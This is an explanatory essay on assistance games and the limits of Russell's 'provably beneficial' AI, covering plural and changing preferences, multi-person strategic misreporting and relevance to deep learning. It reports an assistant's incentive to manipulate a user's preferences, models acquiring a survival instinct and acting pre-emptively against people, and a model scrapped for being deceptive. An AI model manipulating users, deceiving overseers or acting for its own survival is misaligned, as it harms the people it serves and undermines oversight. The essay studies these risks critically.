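An approximate solution is certain to help only if its shortfall from the optimum is smaller than the gain from perfect help. In the coding task, that gain is 4.8. The gain is much smaller for someone who already does nearly as well alone as the best pair would. This is why Chan and colleagues' near-optimal learners did worse with an approximately optimal assistant than with none.

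The 63% guarantee of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues likewise ensures a benefit only to someone who would earn less than 63% of the best pair's reward by working alone. The programmer earns 5 out of 9.8 alone, or 51%, so the guarantee would ensure her a benefit. If she could earn 70% alone, assistance could meet the guarantee and still leave her worse off than no help. The players could record how well she does alone and have her go back to working that way whenever assistance does worse, but the theorem does not include this step.

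A small average shortfall can also come from a rare disaster. An assistant that falls short by 1 on average may fall slightly short on every task, or it may do perfectly on 999 tasks and fall short by 1,000 on the next. Russell's argument gives a reason to expect better solutions to help people more, but it does not follow that a fairly good solution is safe.

The human also has to follow her half of the pair of strategies. In the coding task, two players with clashing codes still earn more than the 5 she earns alone. But an assistant with the wrong model of her can be worse than no assistant. In Chan and colleagues' simulations, this was true for most of the simulated humans when the assistant ignored the fact that they were learning. The 63% guarantee even requires the human to plan for both players.

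### Whether people have a fixed θ

The discussion so far has assumed that the human has a reward function, even if the assistant is wrong about it. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* questions this assumption. Using a reward function means assuming that a person can compare any two outcomes and that her preferences stay the same over time and across contexts. According to the paper, people instead construct their preferences from reasons and values, some of which can't be measured on a common scale.

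Suppose someone is torn between a job in law and a job in music. Often, a slightly higher salary in law wouldn't settle the matter, though it would if she valued the two jobs equally. A reward function can't represent this, because it gives each job a number, and two numbers are either equal or one is larger. An assistant that saw her hesitate would infer that she was nearly indifferent, and might accept whichever offer arrived first.

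One remedy is to give the assistant several reward functions and let it act alone only when they agree. Suppose it manages a woman's diary, and she cares about her career and her family but has no fixed rule for trading one against the other. Moving a meeting adds 3 to her career and 1 to her family life, so the assistant can go ahead. Accepting a weekend conference adds 5 to her career but subtracts 2 from her family life, so it should leave the decision to her. A version of the do-nothing argument still works, since the assistant can always find a policy that makes her no worse off on average by either standard. But the assistant can do less without asking as the number of things she cares about grows.

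Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, objects that such methods only postpone the problem. When the assistant has to act, it must weigh the values, break the tie arbitrarily or ask a person, and asking every time does not scale. He credits assistance games with representing uncertainty, but points out that the assistant is uncertain only about which utility function a person has and cannot consider that the person may have none.

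Spizzirri also argues that facts about what people choose cannot establish what an AI ought to do. Someone may choose an option out of deep conviction, on a whim, or because she misunderstood it, and the record of her choice looks the same. A defender of assistance games can answer that the assistant uses behaviour only to estimate what she wants, which is a factual question, while the designers supply the rule that it should help her get it. Spizzirri replies that this just moves the gap between facts and norms, because treating her values as a utility function is already a normative choice. He is right that the choice needs a defence. The do-nothing proof shows that she gets more of what θ measures, whether or not θ measures the right thing.

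In Noema's *Human-Compatible AI*, Russell responds to the objection from plural values by agreeing that AI must take account of different belief systems and world views, but he calls this "far from impossible to handle". The article also argues that machines could resolve most moral dilemmas wrongly without causing a catastrophe, since human survival is not itself a dilemma. This is a good reason to expect that imperfect values need not be disastrous, which is a weaker claim than that they would be beneficial.

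*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* proposes that a general-purpose assistant should instead meet the standards of a good assistant, as negotiated by everyone with a stake in the matter. Some of the behaviour would be the same, because a good assistant also asks questions and respects decisions. But designers would need a new account of what "provably beneficial" means.

### When the assistant changes what people want

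Suppose a reader likes novels. Her assistant can find novels worth 6 to her, or it can spend a month getting her used to short videos, which are worth 2 to her now but will be worth 10 once her taste has changed. The novels earn the assistant more reward (6 against 2) if the reward depends on what she wants at the start, but the videos earn more (10 against 6) if it depends on what she wants when she reads or watches.

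The basic assistance game fixes θ at the start, which removes this incentive to manipulate her. But the assistant then treats any later change in what she wants as a departure from her real goal. If a friend got her interested in poetry, the assistant would keep looking for novels, and might prefer that she saw less of the friend.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* acknowledges the philosophical problem of how to decide on behalf of a person whose preferences change. It also acknowledges the practical problem of making sure that an AI has no incentive to change people's preferences to ones that are easier to satisfy. Russell believes that recommendation algorithms on social media already do something similar, because in optimizing for clicks they learn to make people more predictable.

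*Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people form preferences partly through their interactions with AI. An alignment method that aims only to satisfy expressed preferences therefore cannot distinguish a system that respects people's agency from one that succeeds by shaping what they want. The do-nothing proof has the same limitation because it compares two totals under one θ. A month of videos made the reader worse off by her old taste and better off by her new one, so the proof does not apply until somebody chooses which θ to use.

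### Several people with different goals

Most assistants affect more than one person. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) give each human a private reward function and have the assistant maximise a combination of them, such as their sum. The players no longer share a reward, because each human wants the assistant to favour her own goals.

This gives people a reason to mislead it. Suppose that Ann wants a room at 20 degrees and Ben wants it at 24. The assistant watches what each of them chooses and sets the average, 22. If Ben chooses 28 instead, the average is 24, exactly what he wants. In general he should choose

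2 × (what he wants) − (what Ann chooses).

Fickinger and colleagues used this formula in a simulation where two humans each demonstrate a route across a grid. The squares have three features, and the assistant learns a single reward function from both routes. The second human cared about the first two features. Her honest route was also her best one when the first human cared only about the first feature, but when the first human cared only about the third, she did better with a distorted route that pulled the inferred reward towards her own.

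Changing how the assistant combines people's choices cannot remove the problem in general. The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in 1973 that almost every voting rule sometimes rewards a voter for misrepresenting her preferences. Fickinger and colleagues apply his theorem to assistants that learn from several people. Ideally, each person would have a strategy that is best whatever the others do. If demonstrations matter little compared with what the assistant does afterwards, and the assistant makes no random choices, this is possible only when there are just two possible outcomes or one person decides.

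### Making it expensive to mislead the assistant

Fickinger and colleagues found that people have less incentive to mislead the assistant when they experience the results of the choices they make while teaching it. Suppose five housemates share a cooking assistant. Two like curry best, two like pizza best, and Sara likes soup best. A night of soup is worth 0.5 to her, pizza 0.3 and curry 0.2. The assistant counts the dish each person chose most often as that person's vote, then cooks the winner for 30 nights.

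If Sara votes honestly, curry and pizza tie, and a coin flip gives her 0.25 a night on average. If she votes for pizza, she gets 0.3 a night, a gain of 1.5 over 30 nights. She should therefore lie if a vote is just an announcement.

Now suppose that each housemate votes by choosing real dinners. To make pizza her most frequent choice, Sara has to choose it on more than half of her nights, and she loses 0.2 each time. If she has 9 nights, she has to lie on 5 and loses 1.0, so she still gains overall by lying. If she has 21 nights, she has to lie on 11 and loses 2.2, so she does better by choosing honestly.

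Fickinger and colleagues prove more generally that if each person clearly prefers one option to the rest, or has several tied for best, enough rounds of real choices make honesty the best strategy whatever the others do. The required number of rounds is proportional to the value of the best option divided by its lead over the second best, so people whose top two options are nearly equal in value need many rounds. With few rounds the effect is modest. For three people, three options and equal time for teaching and use, real choices removed the reason to lie for a ninth of all possible preferences.

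Even when people choose honestly, the assistant may learn too little from their choices to identify the option with the highest total value. Suppose two people value curry at 0.5 and soup at 0.4, while a third values soup at 1 and curry at 0. Curry wins the vote two to one, although its total value is 1.0 and soup's is 1.8. With several people, the assistant can keep losing the same amount in every round, whereas with one perfectly rational human it loses nothing more once it has learned her favourite.

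To learn more than people's favourites, Fickinger and colleagues propose an assistant that carries out a person's choice only the first time she makes it. This gives her a reason to reveal her whole ranking. In the worst case, the best possible total is up to about √(M log M) times what this assistant achieves, where M is the number of options. For 100 options that factor is about 21, ignoring an unstated constant factor, so the guarantee is weak.

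Even if people are honest and the assistant is perfect, the question of who benefits remains open. An assistant that maximises the sum of people's rewards would carry out a plan worth 10 to one housemate and −3 to each of two others. The total rises by 4, as the do-nothing proof requires, but two of the three housemates are worse off. Adding rewards together also assumes that they are on a common scale, which behaviour alone cannot reveal. Fickinger and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that each person's values add up to 1. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* lists comparisons between people among the open problems, along with evil preferences and the wish to be better off than others.

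There will also be many assistants. In his 2024 talk, Russell expects machines that all solve the assistance game to stay out of each other's way, but says that nobody has yet stated this as a theorem and proved it. He sees no prisoner's dilemma between them. A shared goal would rule one out, but assistants could still clash by using different codes, as two players in the coding task can. Assistants that serve different people would not share a goal.

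### Whether the theory applies to deep learning

Some alignment researchers doubt that assistance games matter for the neural networks that companies train. Alex Turner, whose formula for keeping options open appears earlier, thinks with moderate confidence that the framework is mostly irrelevant to modern deep learning. Spizzirri writes that industry has largely moved past assistance games.

Rohin Shah disagrees that assistance games are irrelevant. He divides alignment into two questions, what an AI system should do and how to make it do that. Assistance games are an answer to "what" and deep learning is an answer to "how", so developers can use deep learning to solve assistance games. He counts it as a successful prediction that today's chatbots behave much like assistants, though he doubts that research on assistance games did much to bring them about. Shah now works mostly on the "how"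 question, which he considers more pressing.

Turner and Shah took these positions before the Minecraft results of Laidlaw and colleagues, which support Shah on the narrow point that deep learning can produce a useful assistant in a large game. The option of doing nothing limited the damage in practice, as in the proof. The assistant trained with PPO hardly acted, and the simulated human did about as well with it as alone.

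These are test results, however, and no theorem covers the trained network. Russell originally hoped for systems so well understood that nobody would need to test them. The do-nothing proof describes an assistant that maximises the human's expected reward. It does not help show that a particular network does this, which is part of Shah's "how" question.

Russell himself argues that language models are a poor starting point. In the 2024 talk, he says that training a system to imitate people, who have goals, is likely to give it goals too, which it will then pursue for itself instead of helping people achieve theirs. His example is a chatbot that tries to persuade a user to marry it. According to Hindustan Times' *AI that learns from humans is picking up our survival instinct* (2026), he returned to the idea in November 2026, warning that a survival instinct would give AI systems a reason to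 act pre-emptively against people if they faced a general threat. If he is right, a language model already has the wrong goals before developers train it in an assistance game, and a good score in the game would not prove that those goals had gone.

Russell therefore also recommends other kinds of AI. One would be built from components, such as probabilistic programs, that engineers understand and can analyse as they would a power plant. Another is a "formal oracle", which can only choose the next valid step in a proof or calculation. He expects such an oracle to be reasonably easy to prove safe, though it would not be an assistant in the sense of the game.

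### Russell's position in 2026

Russell still defends making AI uncertain about human goals, and he presents assistance games as unfinished. In 2024 he said that the field was not ready to tell people to throw away ChatGPT and buy an assistance-game solver instead. In July 2026 Ananthakrishnan, Russell and others published the 63% guarantee.

About two months later, OpenAI scrapped a model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra, after tests showed that the model was deceptive and otherwise misaligned. In The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible* (2026), Russell commented that it was about time. InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the same interview, adds that he regrets introducing the term "value alignment" in 2014. He thinks the term leads people to imagine either a machine that knows exactly what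 humans want, which he considers unattainable, or a single procedure after which the machine can run by itself. This is consistent with his case for assistance games, in which the assistant can be useful without ever being certain of θ.

In November he again proposed AI that remains uncertain about its goals. Daily Baltic's *Russell warns open-weight AI could put weapons in billions of hands* (2026) reports that he also said such a system should put humanity's interests above those of the individual user when it lacks information. This departs from the basic game, where the assistant serves one person, and raises the difficulties that Fickinger and colleagues describe.

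Russell does not expect companies to adopt this approach by themselves. In New Delhi in February, he said that the heads of the main AI companies want to "disarm" but cannot do so alone, because competitors would overtake them and investors would remove them (Fortune, 2026). He wants governments to require certification before a model goes on the market, as they do for passenger aircraft. In the 2024 talk he conceded that "safe" is too vague a property for developers to prove. He suggested instead requiring them to show, with high confidence, that their systems will not cross clearly defined red lines, such as copying themselves without permission or breaking into other computers.
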